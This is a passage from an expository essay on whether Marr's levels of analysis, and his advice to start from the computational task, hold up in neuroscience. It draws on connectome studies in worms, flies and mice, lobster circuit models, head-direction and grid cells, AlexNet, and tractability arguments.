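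The last method was dimensionality reduction, which describes thousands of signals as mixtures of a few underlying ones. Jonas and Kording used six because that number gave the most interpretable results. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method found these real features of the processor without any help, but Jonas and Kording could identify them only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Knowing that a machine has a clock also isn't enough to work out what it computes.

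### Was it a fair test?

An obvious objection is that a processor is not much like a brain. Engineers designed it, it has no noise, and its transistors have far fewer inputs than neurons do. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but point out that many of them should make the chip easier to understand. It is small and has a clear architecture, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

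This answer works better for some methods than for others. When Hubel and Wiesel measured tuning, they chose what the animal saw and watched the cells respond. Nobody varied the input to the chip, because the games just started up, and the brightness of a pixel is an output of the console. The chip's tuning curves therefore show the danger of relying on correlations alone, but they are less relevant to experiments in which the physiologist controls the stimulus.

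Another reply, which Jonas and Kording largely accept, is that they applied the methods without hypotheses. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one, and lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes describing the chip one module at a time and then using the connectome to put the modules together. But it adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

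Jonas and Kording suggest methods that might also do better, such as searching explicitly for hierarchical structure or combining data from several processors. They claim only that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor with their current approaches, not that they never could.

*Neuroscience needs behavior* asks whether one can infer the processes behind behaviour by examining the processor. It calls the experiment's result sobering because the right answer was available from the start. The experiment supports Marr's premise that describing what parts do doesn't explain why they do it, but it doesn't show that a theory must come first, or even that a theory would have been enough, because nobody repeated the analysis with a theory to see how much better it went.

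It also matters which theory one has. The instructions for *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program, and the chip would run any other program just as readily, so even a perfect theory of the game would have been little use for understanding the chip. In hindsight, the lesion results hinted at this, since far more transistors were necessary for all three games than for any one game alone. A researcher who followed this up might have asked what the games had in common, and so used the data to reach a better idea of the task.

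### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had most of its wiring diagram since 1986. People often cite the worm as proof that wiring isn't enough to explain how a brain works. *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* makes this argument, but accepts that knowing the connections helps physiologists design experiments. Cornelia Bargmann, who has studied the worm for decades, objects to the idea that nobody knows how its brain works, telling Scientific American "Yes, we do!" in *The Connectome Debate*.

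The worm's response to touch is a good example of what the wiring explained. A worm backs away when touched near its head and moves forwards when touched near its tail. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to identify neurons that might be responsible, then killed them with a laser and watched how the worms behaved. They found separate routes from the touch-sensitive cells to the neurons that drive backward and forward movement. The wiring reduced the number of cells worth testing, but the researchers already knew what the circuit did from watching worms respond to touch.

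The functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown, according to Emmons (2024) in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*. He used newer and more complete wiring diagrams to divide the network into ten communities, which he could relate to broad categories of behaviour.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the wiring predicts the spread of activity. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded which other neurons responded. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. For comparison, they simulated the network from its wiring, using gene expression to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit.

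Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses. Overall, though, R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit their own measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but remained poor.

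One reason is that neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they don't touch. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted activity somewhat better. Even between directly connected cells, chemistry can mislead. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one transmitter, but it actually excites AIY by releasing peptides. (The experiment had limits of its own: the worms could not move about, and their genetic modifications made them less active than ordinary worms.)

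The worm is weaker evidence for Marr than it seems. A connectome records which cells connect to each other, but it leaves out much of what Marr would have assigned to the implementational level, such as the strength of those connections and the chemicals around them. A theory of why a worm avoids touch would not supply these facts. So when researchers can't predict activity from the wiring, they may lack data about the mechanism rather than a theory of the task.

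### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) list what one needs to know besides the wiring, including how individual neurons behave over time and how chemicals called neuromodulators change that behaviour. Some of their evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons whose connections physiologists know well. It controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters and generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts one after another in a fixed order.

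Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the properties of such a circuit must be set. They built a model with seven synapses connecting three cells, a pacemaker called AB/PD and two followers called LP and PY. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell, and each cell came in five or six versions. They simulated every combination, a total of 5⁶ × 6⁴, or 20,250,000, circuits.

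About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 were within the normal range. These circuits had little else in common. In one pair with very similar rhythms, every synapse strength and cell property they compared differed by at least a factor of three.

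The one exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens, the second-lowest strength above zero, in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. This synapse is weak in real animals too. A researcher looking at a single circuit could not have known that this value mattered while most of the others could vary across the whole range.

Besides finding that different settings can produce the same rhythm, the study found that circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their cells had different properties. The wiring alone therefore does not determine a circuit's rhythm.

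These results come from models, so they show only what can work. Real neurons of the same type do differ severalfold in their electrical properties between animals, but that doesn't prove that lobsters use the full range available. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out how animals build their circuits. More recent modelling in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* found similar freedom, with seven of 15 parameters spanning more than 94% of their allowed range in circuits with closely matched rhythms. This result also doesn't show how much of the range lobsters use.

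The study supports Marr's point that several mechanisms can serve one function, and the most useful description of the 452,516 circuits is the rhythm they share. But Prinz and colleagues took that rhythm from recordings of lobsters and did not need to explain why the bursts should come in that order. They could sort the circuits using only a description of the output, which is less than a computational theory. Even with a complete theory of what the rhythm does for digestion, they would not have known which of the successful circuits a particular lobster has.

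### Adding a task to the fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined a wiring diagram with a task to study the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. Its circuits repeat across the eye in a nearly regular pattern, so the researchers pieced together measurements of small regions and tiled the result to make a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types.

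The wiring did not include every property they needed. They set whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory mostly from the genes that each cell type expresses. They also assumed that cells of the same type behave alike and that a connection's effect is proportional to its number of synapses. That left 734 unknown parameters, which describe each cell type's response speed and resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. A network of about this size with unrestricted connections would have about 2.2 billion.

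To find the 734 numbers, they trained the network to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in clips from *Sintel*, an animated film. A second network translated the cells' activity into an estimate of this motion. It received the activity at only one moment at a time, so the simulated fly neurons had to detect the motion.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such models without using recordings of neural activity, then compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies. Physiologists had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker, and the models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones.

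By removing one ingredient at a time, Lappalainen and colleagues could see what each contributed:

| Information given to the model | Prefers brighter or darker | Responds selectively to direction | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, signs and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring and signs, but random values for the unknown numbers | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
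| Training, signs and cell-to-cell connections, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |

The wiring and the signs of its connections are therefore enough to predict a cell's preference for brighter or darker light, without a task. Direction selectivity also depends on timing, and training found suitable values for it. But training could not replace the wiring. Models given only the list of which cell types connect, and left to learn the rest, predicted neural activity poorly. To get the preferred direction right, a model needed both the task and the number of synapses at each connection.

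Even together, these did not always give a single answer. For T4c, a cell type that prefers upward motion, the 50 models fell into three groups. T4c correctly preferred upward motion in the first group, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group did only slightly better than the others. In the downward group, two of the cell types that feed into T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A single recording from T4c would rule out the wrong groups and also settle the preferences of those two types.

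The success may also depend on how sparse the wiring is. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct the activity of the networks' units from their connections and the task. When only 10% of possible connections existed, the typical correlation with the true activity was 0.85. It fell to 0.38 when 80% existed, because a denser network has more ways to perform the same task. When they also had rough measurements of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was.

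This is good evidence for a modest version of Marr's claim, that knowledge of the task is needed in addition to circuit data. It is weaker evidence that a computational theory must come first. The training required examples of correct answers, but nobody had to state why estimating motion is useful to a fly, or which facts about the world make the estimate possible. Besides, Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion because decades of experiments had shown that this part of the brain detects it. The model was not trained on recordings from those experiments, but the recordings had already helped determine its goal.

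### Reading function from a wiring diagram

Some researchers have recently started with connections and asked what they are for. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) combined the wiring of a cubic millimetre of tissue with recordings from the same animal. The accompanying studies found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect with one another across layers and areas of the visual cortex. To measure similarity, the researchers used an artificial network that had learned to predict the cells' activity from what the mouse saw. They did not need a theory of what the cells compute, but the rule they found does not explain why similar cells should connect.

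Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, went further and predicted the function of six cell types in the fly's visual system from their connections, before anyone had tested it. He proposed that the cells signal the orientation of lines and edges and belong to a circuit for seeing form. If recordings confirm this, researchers will have identified the cells' task from their wiring.

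But Seung relied on more than the wiring to identify this function. Neuroscientists have known about cells tuned to orientation since Hubel and Wiesel found them in cats, so he knew what kind of circuit to look for. To recognise an adder on an unfamiliar chip, engineers likewise need to know what addition is and how a circuit might carry it out, but they don't need to know beforehand that the chip adds.

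## Where theory led and where data led in neuroscience

Seung went from wiring to function, the reverse of the order Marr recommended. Computational neuroscientists still disagree about the value of Marr's scheme. Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow debated it at a 2019 Cambridge symposium on Marr's legacy, and the *Journal of Physiology* published both sides in 2024.

### The case for the levels and the case against

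In *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Lengyel (2024) argues that the levels are still valuable nearly forty years after *Vision*. The University of Basel's *Three Levels of Analyses* describes his approach as pluralistic, extending Marr's insight to current research. A pluralist can keep all three of Marr's questions without agreeing that researchers must answer them in a fixed order.

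In *Memory, modelling and Marr*, Willshaw, Dayan and Morris (2015) use the hippocampus to explain why interpreting circuit data requires a theory of the task. They argue that the circuits of this brain structure, which people need to form new memories of events, would seem incomprehensibly complicated without the idea that a memory system should recover a whole memory from a part of it.

They also think neuroscientists can't average over the details as physicists do. The gas laws work without describing individual molecules because molecules are statistically alike. Neurons and synapses differ from one another, small differences can have large effects, and there are far too many of them to measure. Some of the differences may serve a goal. For example, synapse strengths might be set to keep excitation from outweighing inhibition, and someone who measured millions of synapses without that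 idea would probably miss the pattern.

But Willshaw and colleagues don't want theorists to work alone either. The best possible solution to a task usually takes far too much computation, so a brain has to approximate, and its hardware determines which approximations work well.

In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) writes that he grew up revering the levels and used to teach them in summer courses. He now thinks Marr unduly favoured the computational level and that the advice to start there was "simply wrong". He accepts that it has worked for fairly easy problems, such as locating a sound, but thinks that for hard ones, such as recognising objects, it is difficult even to say what the system should compute.

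Pillow adds that data-driven research has led to basic discoveries that nobody anticipated by analysing the task. His examples are grid cells, hippocampal replay, and the "up" and "down" states in which cortical neurons are alternately active and quiet. (He also doubts that the levels can be kept apart in a brain, and he acknowledges that his own work is mostly data-driven.)

### Locating a sound

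A sound from the right reaches the right ear first. Suppose your ears are 20 cm apart and the source is 20 degrees to the right. If we ignore the head in between, the sound travels about 7 cm farther (20 cm × sin 20°) to reach the left ear, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. A listener who can measure this delay can work out the direction.

In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could detect the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears. In a simple version, five neurons sit in a row, labelled A to E. A fibre from the left ear reaches A first, and its signal takes another 0.1 milliseconds to reach each neuron after that. A fibre from the right ear starts at E and runs the other way. Each neuron fires only if both signals reach it at the same moment.

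If the sound comes from straight ahead, the signals meet in the middle, at C. If it reaches the right ear 0.2 milliseconds early, they meet at B. The right-ear signal takes 0.3 milliseconds to travel from E to B, while the left-ear signal starts 0.2 milliseconds later and takes 0.1 to arrive. The position of the active neuron therefore indicates the sound's direction.

Jeffress proposed the circuit long before there was any experimental evidence for it, as Pillow notes. Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found delay lines in the brainstem of the barn owl. Fibres from the two ears enter the same group of neurons from opposite sides, and signals take longer to reach neurons further along each fibre.

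This is a success for theory, but mammals may not use the same circuit. In guinea pigs and gerbils, many neurons that compare signals from the two ears respond best to delays longer than the animal's small head can produce, so they would be of little use in Jeffress's row. Some physiologists think that such animals instead compare the overall activity of two broad groups of neurons, one on each side of the brain. The theory of the task holds in either case, because the delay still indicates the direction. Jeffress added an algorithm and a guess about the wiring, and researchers needed recordings to find out which animals these apply to.

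### A compass in the fly

In 1990 Jeffrey Taube and colleagues described head-direction cells in rats. Each cell fires when the rat's head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. Many keep firing in the dark, so the brain must store the heading and update it as the animal turns. This task resembles that of the network that holds the eyes still, but it uses the head's turning speed instead of the eye's velocity.

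Theorists in the 1990s proposed that a ring attractor does this. In a simple example, eight cells form a circle, one for every 45 degrees. Each excites its neighbours, and strong inhibition suppresses the rest, so activity settles into a single bump. Because the connections are the same all the way round, the bump is equally stable at every position and stays put when there is no input. Signals about turning move the bump, by two cells for a quarter turn.

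In *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues (1994) combined simple ingredients, including attractor dynamics and connections that strengthen with use. Their model reproduced most of the known properties of head-direction cells, and they thought fairly straightforward experiments could test its predictions.

The best evidence eventually came from the fruit fly. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman fixed a fly's head in place and let the fly walk on a ball floating on air, surrounded by a display that moved with its steps. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how they used a microscope to watch activity in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure. The cells they recorded divide the ring into 16 wedges, and at certain headings a bump of activity covered about five or six of them.

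*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists the ways this activity matched the theory. The bump followed a visual cue and persisted without one. When the fly saw two competing cues, the bump settled on one and occasionally switched to the other. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues replaced the fly's own bump with an artificial one by stimulating cells with light, and the circuit then maintained the new heading.

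Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, identified neurons that respond to turns in only one direction. These neurons' connections to the compass cells could move the bump around in darkness, as turning signals do in ring-attractor models.

The fly's anatomy matches the models more closely than the theory required. The models arrange cells in a ring according to the direction each one prefers, but the cells themselves could be scattered anywhere in the brain. The way the bump moves is weaker evidence for the theory. Kakaria and de Bivort count both sliding and jumping to a new position as typical of a ring attractor. *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex* points to the sudden transitions in the fly data while proposing that the ellipsoid body has a limited number of separate stable states. If a ring attractor can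 produce both kinds of movement, observing one of them does little to test the theory.

Theory also left the details of the wiring open. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the corresponding circuits in flies and locusts and found that both can work as ring attractors. The fly's circuit responds faster to turns because its pattern of inhibition is different, while the locust's tolerates more noise because it has extra connections.

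The evidence in mammals is less complete. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, nobody has yet been able to measure how mammalian head-direction cells connect to one another, although their combined activity seems to move along a ring of possible states. *A Spiking Neural Network Model of Rodent Head Direction* notes that many models depend on excitatory connections within one brain region, but anatomists have found no evidence of these connections.

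In research on head direction, theory came before the discovery of the circuit but after some recordings. Chang, Huang and Lo (2023) recount in *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* that researchers first studied head direction extensively in rodents, then proposed high-level models, and only recently worked out a detailed circuit in the fly. Theorists knew that the brain represents heading because physiologists had found cells that do so.

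### Grid cells and replay

Grid cells, which May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group described in 2005, are a better example of data coming first. Place cells, discovered in the hippocampus in 1971, each typically fire when a rat is in one part of a room. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many places that form a regular triangular grid across the floor.

Nobody seems to have predicted this pattern from what a navigating animal needs. But McNaughton, Barnes and colleagues (1996), in *Deciphering the Hippocampal Polyglot*, had already used recordings to propose that place cells and head-direction cells belong to a preconfigured network that represents two-dimensional space and measures it by the animal's own movement. Their proposal did not include a triangular pattern.

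Theories of what the pattern is for came afterwards. Many theorists think that grid cells help an animal keep track of its position by adding up its movements. Others have pointed out that grids of different sizes make an efficient code. On a straight track, for example, one set of cells might repeat its pattern every 30 cm and another every 40 cm. At 50 cm, a rat is 20 cm into a cycle of the first set and 10 cm into a cycle of the second, and this combination doesn't recur until 170 cm. Together, the two sets can therefore distinguish positions over a stretch of 120 cm, although neither can do so alone over more than 40 cm. These theories are compatible, and researchers haven't settled what grid cells are for.

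Replay fits Pillow's argument less well. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Marr's 1971 theory of the hippocampus had already given a reason to expect something like this. As Willshaw and colleagues explain, Marr thought the hippocampus stores the day's events, at most one per second or about 100,000 a day, and passes them to the neocortex overnight, because no new sensations arrive then to cause unwanted changes at the synapses.

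Marr's theory was wrong in other ways. He assumed that the hippocampus inherits random patterns from the neocortex, whereas place cells and grid cells form an orderly representation of space. Neuroscientists also no longer accept that memories simply move from one structure to the other. They think both structures record an event as it happens, and that the hippocampus then helps to stabilise the cortical record, usually over much longer than a night. Some also link the hippocampus to planning, partly because sequences of place-cell activity can trace a path a rat is about to take. It is therefore still unclear what replay does, and it may have more than one function.

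The history of the hippocampus also shows how data can mislead. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM to treat his epilepsy, he could no longer form long-term memories. Researchers then damaged the hippocampus in monkeys and rats and found that the animals could still learn. Because the rats had trouble giving up old habits, some researchers concluded that the hippocampus inhibits behaviour. Marr either didn't know about these experiments or ignored them. Researchers didn't reproduce the memory loss in animals until several years later.

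Ideas like Marr's later helped experimenters decide what to test. If CA3, a region of the hippocampus, completes partial memories, then damage there should matter most when an animal has few cues. Researchers bred mice whose CA3 cells lacked a receptor that synapses need in order to change. These mice could find a hidden platform in a pool when they could see all the usual landmarks, but did badly when only one remained. Researchers who tested the mice only with every landmark in place could easily have concluded that the receptor made no difference.

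### Marr's theory of vision and trained networks

Pillow's most serious example is Marr's own research programme. Marr thought that vision produces three descriptions in turn. The primal sketch records edges, blobs and the ends of lines in the image, and groups them. The 2½-D sketch then maps the visible surfaces from the viewer's position. The 3-D model describes an object's shape as a hierarchy of parts, independent of viewpoint. It represents a person roughly as one cylinder, which divides into a head, a trunk and limbs, and an arm divides again into an upper arm, a forearm and a hand. To recognise an object, the visual system compares this model with stored models of known objects.

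Marr had a good reason for wanting a description of objects that doesn't depend on viewpoint. Poggio later estimated that a single object can produce 100 million distinguishable images, assuming about 1,000 positions in the visual field, 1,000 rotations in depth, 10 rotations in the image plane and 10 sizes. By comparison, people can distinguish perhaps 100 to 1,000 types of dog. A system that could discount changes of position, angle and size might learn a new face from a single example.

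In autumn 2012, AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, won a contest to label photographs using a thousand categories. The correct label wasn't among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The runner-up combined image features designed by people with a classifier that learned from examples, so engineers had already moved away from Marr's full scheme before deep networks took over.

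Such networks did better partly because each of Marr's stages depends on the one before. If a program can't recover the surfaces of a cat lying in long grass, it can't build a 3-D model of the cat. A network can use fur, ears or any other clue that helps predict the label, without first working out the cat's shape. Training also adjusts all its layers together to reduce errors in the final answer, whereas Marr had to justify each intermediate description separately.

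Marr's 3-D models also suit some objects much better than others. Cylinders can roughly describe a horse, but they help little with a crumpled shirt, or with telling apart two breeds of dog that differ mainly in their coats. For many categories, nobody can write down which shapes belong and which don't, but labelled photographs can still provide examples of both.

The amount of data also mattered. The New York Review of Books recounts that early computer scientists concluded a seeing robot would need an enormous memory full of pictures of everything it might meet, so they restricted their programs to toy blocks and office desks. AlexNet did need an enormous number of pictures, but only during training. Afterwards it used its learned connection strengths and didn't need to search through the pictures.

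Few people close to Marr's programme expected deep networks to perform so well. In May 2012, a few months before AlexNet's win, Poggio called them "likely to be just a distraction". He quoted Marr's 1975 objection that neural-network theories leave open which functions one wants to implement, and why. Poggio was badly wrong about how well the networks would perform, but the complaint that they explain little is harder to dismiss, because nobody learned from AlexNet's success what makes a cat recognisable.

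AlexNet did only part of what Marr wanted from vision. It could label a photograph "cat", but it did not give the cat's distance or the slope of the cushion under it. Marr began from the everyday idea that to see is "to know what is where by looking", and AlexNet supplied only the "what". The cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman argues that taking Marr's method seriously means questioning even this starting point.

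In *Marr's vision*, Glennerster quotes an early reviewer of *Vision* who predicted that Marr's maxims would be vindicated even if none of his detailed hypotheses survived. Writing 25 years after the book appeared, Glennerster thought most researchers would agree that Marr's strategy of dividing the problem into levels had become unquestioned. Marr recommended his method partly because he expected it to produce lasting theories, so the fate of his account of recognition is some evidence against the method, although a good method can produce a wrong theory.

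### Easy problems and hard ones

Pillow's division between easy and hard problems fits some of these cases well. In both sound localisation and head direction, the answer is a single angle, and a theorist can write down how to calculate it. But theorists didn't foresee grid cells, even though keeping track of position is almost as easy to describe as keeping track of heading. Human memory is a hard problem, yet Marr anticipated a plausible function for replay in his theory of it.

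The claim that starting with a computational theory works for easy problems may also be circular, if "easy" means that someone can state compactly what the system should compute. Marr's division between Type 1 and Type 2 theories is much the same as the division between easy and hard problems, and it is just as difficult to apply before someone has solved the problem.

Pillow's argument also covers two kinds of data. Physiologists discovered grid cells and replay by recording from brains, whereas AlexNet learned from labeled photographs. The defeat of Marr's account of recognition therefore shows the value of training on examples of the task, but gives little support to starting with circuit data. Physiology did contribute, since the alternating layers of such networks are based on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, but the designers needed only a rough idea from the visual cortex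 rather than a wiring diagram.

A defender of Marr can go further and argue that training a network is a way of starting from the task. Before training begins, someone has to choose the inputs, the correct outputs and the penalty for mistakes. AlexNet's designers also used the fact that a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left. They built this into the network by applying the same filters all over the image, so the network did not have to learn each feature separately at every position.

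Poggio proposed adding learning to Marr's scheme as a level above computation. He observed that if we know how to make a machine learn to recognise objects, we can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithms and constraints the machine ends up using. He said some researchers consider this an adequate explanation, but he did not. Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on 3-D models, replied that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms.

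Nishihara's point supports part of Marr's position, because mathematicians can study why a method that fits old examples should also work on new ones. But a general theory of learning applies to recognizing speech as well as recognizing cats in photographs, so it can't replace a theory of what vision computes. As with the simulated fly, training requires someone to specify the right answers, but not to explain why they are right. AlexNet's designers had labels for over a million photographs, and they got a working algorithm without first having the explanation Marr wanted.

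## Whether the levels are independent of one another

Starting with the task makes sense only if one can study it separately from the brain that performs it. Marr thought this was possible because the levels are "coupled, but only loosely", and explaining each one raises issues "rather independent of the other two". But when the imaginary sceptic in the last chapter of *Vision* asks whether the levels are really independent, Marr answers "Not really". These statements are consistent because independence can mean several things.

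### Three meanings of independence

Two levels are logically independent if the facts at one don't settle the facts at the other. They are explanatorily independent if each can explain something by itself. They are independent in research if scientists can study either one without studying the other.

The computational level doesn't determine the algorithmic level, because different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, bubble sort goes through a list of names repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort divides the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results. Both produce the same alphabetical list, so you can't tell which method a program uses just from knowing that it sorts. But if you know every step of the method, you can work out that it sorts. Love (2020) points out in *Levels of biological plausibility* that a system can't start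 computing a different function while its algorithm stays the same.

The algorithm determines what the system computes, but it is logically independent of the reason for the computation. The same steps could sort the entries in a phone book or an index, and you can't tell which from the steps alone.

Logical independence doesn't make it sensible to study the levels separately. Bubble sort needs about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 names and about four times as many for 2,000. Merge sort needs about 10,000 for 1,000 names and a little over twice as many for 2,000. Someone who can't see inside the program can therefore time it on lists of different lengths and make a good guess at the method. Love uses sorting to show that knowing the task helps with this guess, because it limits the candidates to methods that sort.

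Marr relied most on explanatory independence. A popular objection to his approach was that brains work in parallel while computers work one step at a time. He replied that this is only a difference between algorithms, since any parallel program can be rewritten as a serial one, and so it gives no reason to think that a computer couldn't perform the same task. He was right, but the serial program may take much longer to run, which matters to an animal that has to act in time.

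### Where Marr allowed influence from below

Marr always expected the hardware to influence the choice of algorithm. In a few places he also let the hardware influence the computation. For example, he suspected that neurons can't solve Horn's equations for shape from shading and that people use a cruder method.

Syntax is a more surprising case, because Marr had offered Chomsky's theory of it as a model computational theory. English speakers can ask "What did you say that Mary bought?" but not "What did you hear the rumour that Mary bought?" Linguists can describe such restrictions, but the restrictions often look arbitrary. Mitchell Marcus studied how a processor of limited power might analyse sentences, and whether its limits would produce the restrictions Chomsky had found. Marr thought some of the "rather ad hoc restrictions" in the theory might result from limits of this kind.

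If so, linguists could describe the restriction accurately by studying sentences alone, but they could not learn from sentences why it exists, because the reason would be a fact about the processor. Marr's top level is supposed to include the reason for a computation, so in this case part of the computational theory would depend on the levels below it.

### Many levels of organisation

In *The Computational Brain* (1992), Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski objected that Marr treats the physical brain as a single level, although it has many levels of organisation. One can ask all three of Marr's questions about a single neuron as well as a network, so there is no single scale at which computation ends and implementation begins.

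McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, had already suggested how to keep Marr's questions without his fixed number of levels. He thinks that moving between Marr's levels combines a change of grain with a change of context. A change of grain replaces a part with its smaller components, while a change of context keeps the part the same size but describes it by its role. For example, the same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it is above the fuel jets and a throttle if it is below them. Likewise, the same number in a computer's memory can be an instruction at one point in a program and data at another.

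McClamrock concludes that researchers have to discover how many levels a system has. At each level, they can ask how the structure works, what its parts contribute to the whole, and what implements its basic operations. Another program, rather than hardware, may implement those operations.

In 1985, the psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed with James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who modelled memory with networks of simple units, about which level those networks belonged to. Broadbent thought that traditional psychological theories described the algorithm and that the networks merely implemented it. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their networks were at the algorithmic level too. McClamrock thought the two sides had little to disagree about, because a system can have several algorithmic levels, one inside another.

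In *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also accepts that there are many levels, but he criticises Churchland and Sejnowski for assuming that all of them compute. He would accept this for a computer, whose processor, circuits and logic gates all compute something, but he thinks it is a separate question whether a brain computes at all. He also denies that anyone can neatly separate algorithms from their implementation, because knowing which algorithms a machine can run requires knowing its architecture.

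The objection defeats the idea that the brain has exactly three layers, but Marr's distinction is between questions and doesn't require that idea. The objection also shows that we can explain a machine without describing its parts only if those parts behave well enough over its normal range, and whether they do is a fact about the parts. McClamrock notes that an adding machine that goes wrong only for numbers with more than a million digits is still, for most purposes, an adder, but one that goes wrong above 7 is not.

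### Functions that take too long to compute

Even a perfectly reliable brain has limited time. Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, uses this limit to rule out some computational theories. If no brain could compute a function in a realistic amount of time, people don't compute it, however well it suits the task.

Consider a theory on which people decide what to believe by finding the most coherent set of beliefs. A detective must decide whether the butler is guilty and whether the maid and the cook are honest. The maid says she saw the butler do it, so her honesty fits with his guilt. The cook gives the butler an alibi, so the cook's honesty conflicts with his guilt. The maid and the cook have always told the same story before, so the maid's honesty fits with the cook's. No verdict satisfies all three constraints, but the detective can satisfy two by believing the maid,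 disbelieving the cook and concluding that the butler is guilty.

The detective can accept or reject each claim, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to check. Every further claim doubles the number. Suppose a brain could check a million combinations a second:

| Number of claims | Combinations | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
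| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |

A brain that worked a thousand times as fast could deal with only about ten more claims in the same time.

A problem can have a large number of possible combinations and still be easy to solve. Twenty names can be put in more than 10¹⁸ different orders, but merge sort finds the right one with at most 69 comparisons. Finding the most coherent set of beliefs, however, is NP-hard. Nobody has found an exact method for any NP-hard problem that avoids a combinatorial explosion, and most mathematicians believe that none exists.

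Many cognitive scientists respond that the brain uses a heuristic, a quick method that usually gets close to the right answer. The detective, for example, might settle one claim at a time and never go back. But van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that a heuristic doesn't explain how people compute the original function. For some inputs the heuristic gives a different answer from the function, so the computational theory and the algorithm make conflicting predictions about what a person will do. If the person gives the heuristic's answer, the computational theory is wrong.

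Van Rooij and colleagues prove that such conflicts must arise on infinitely many inputs, although people might never meet most of them. If a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem failed on only a finite number of inputs, a programmer could store the correct answers to those inputs in a table. The heuristic and the table would then make a fast exact method, which an NP-hard problem can't have.

Van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising the computational theory instead. For example, the detective may have sixty beliefs but seriously doubt only ten. With the other fifty settled, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to check. Problems like this are called fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the explosive growth in computing time depends only on a quantity that can stay small, here the number of beliefs in doubt. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases in which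 human abilities are consistent with this requirement but break the stricter rule that computing time must never explode as the whole input grows.

This is a friendly amendment to Marr's scheme, because tractability is a property of the function itself and one can establish it without recording from any neurons. The amendment still refutes Marr's claim that the task alone determines the computational theory, because the time available and the number of beliefs people doubt at once are facts about people. Marr had met this problem in chess, where exhaustive search is a good theory of the game but can't be a theory of how people play it.

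### The cost of computing

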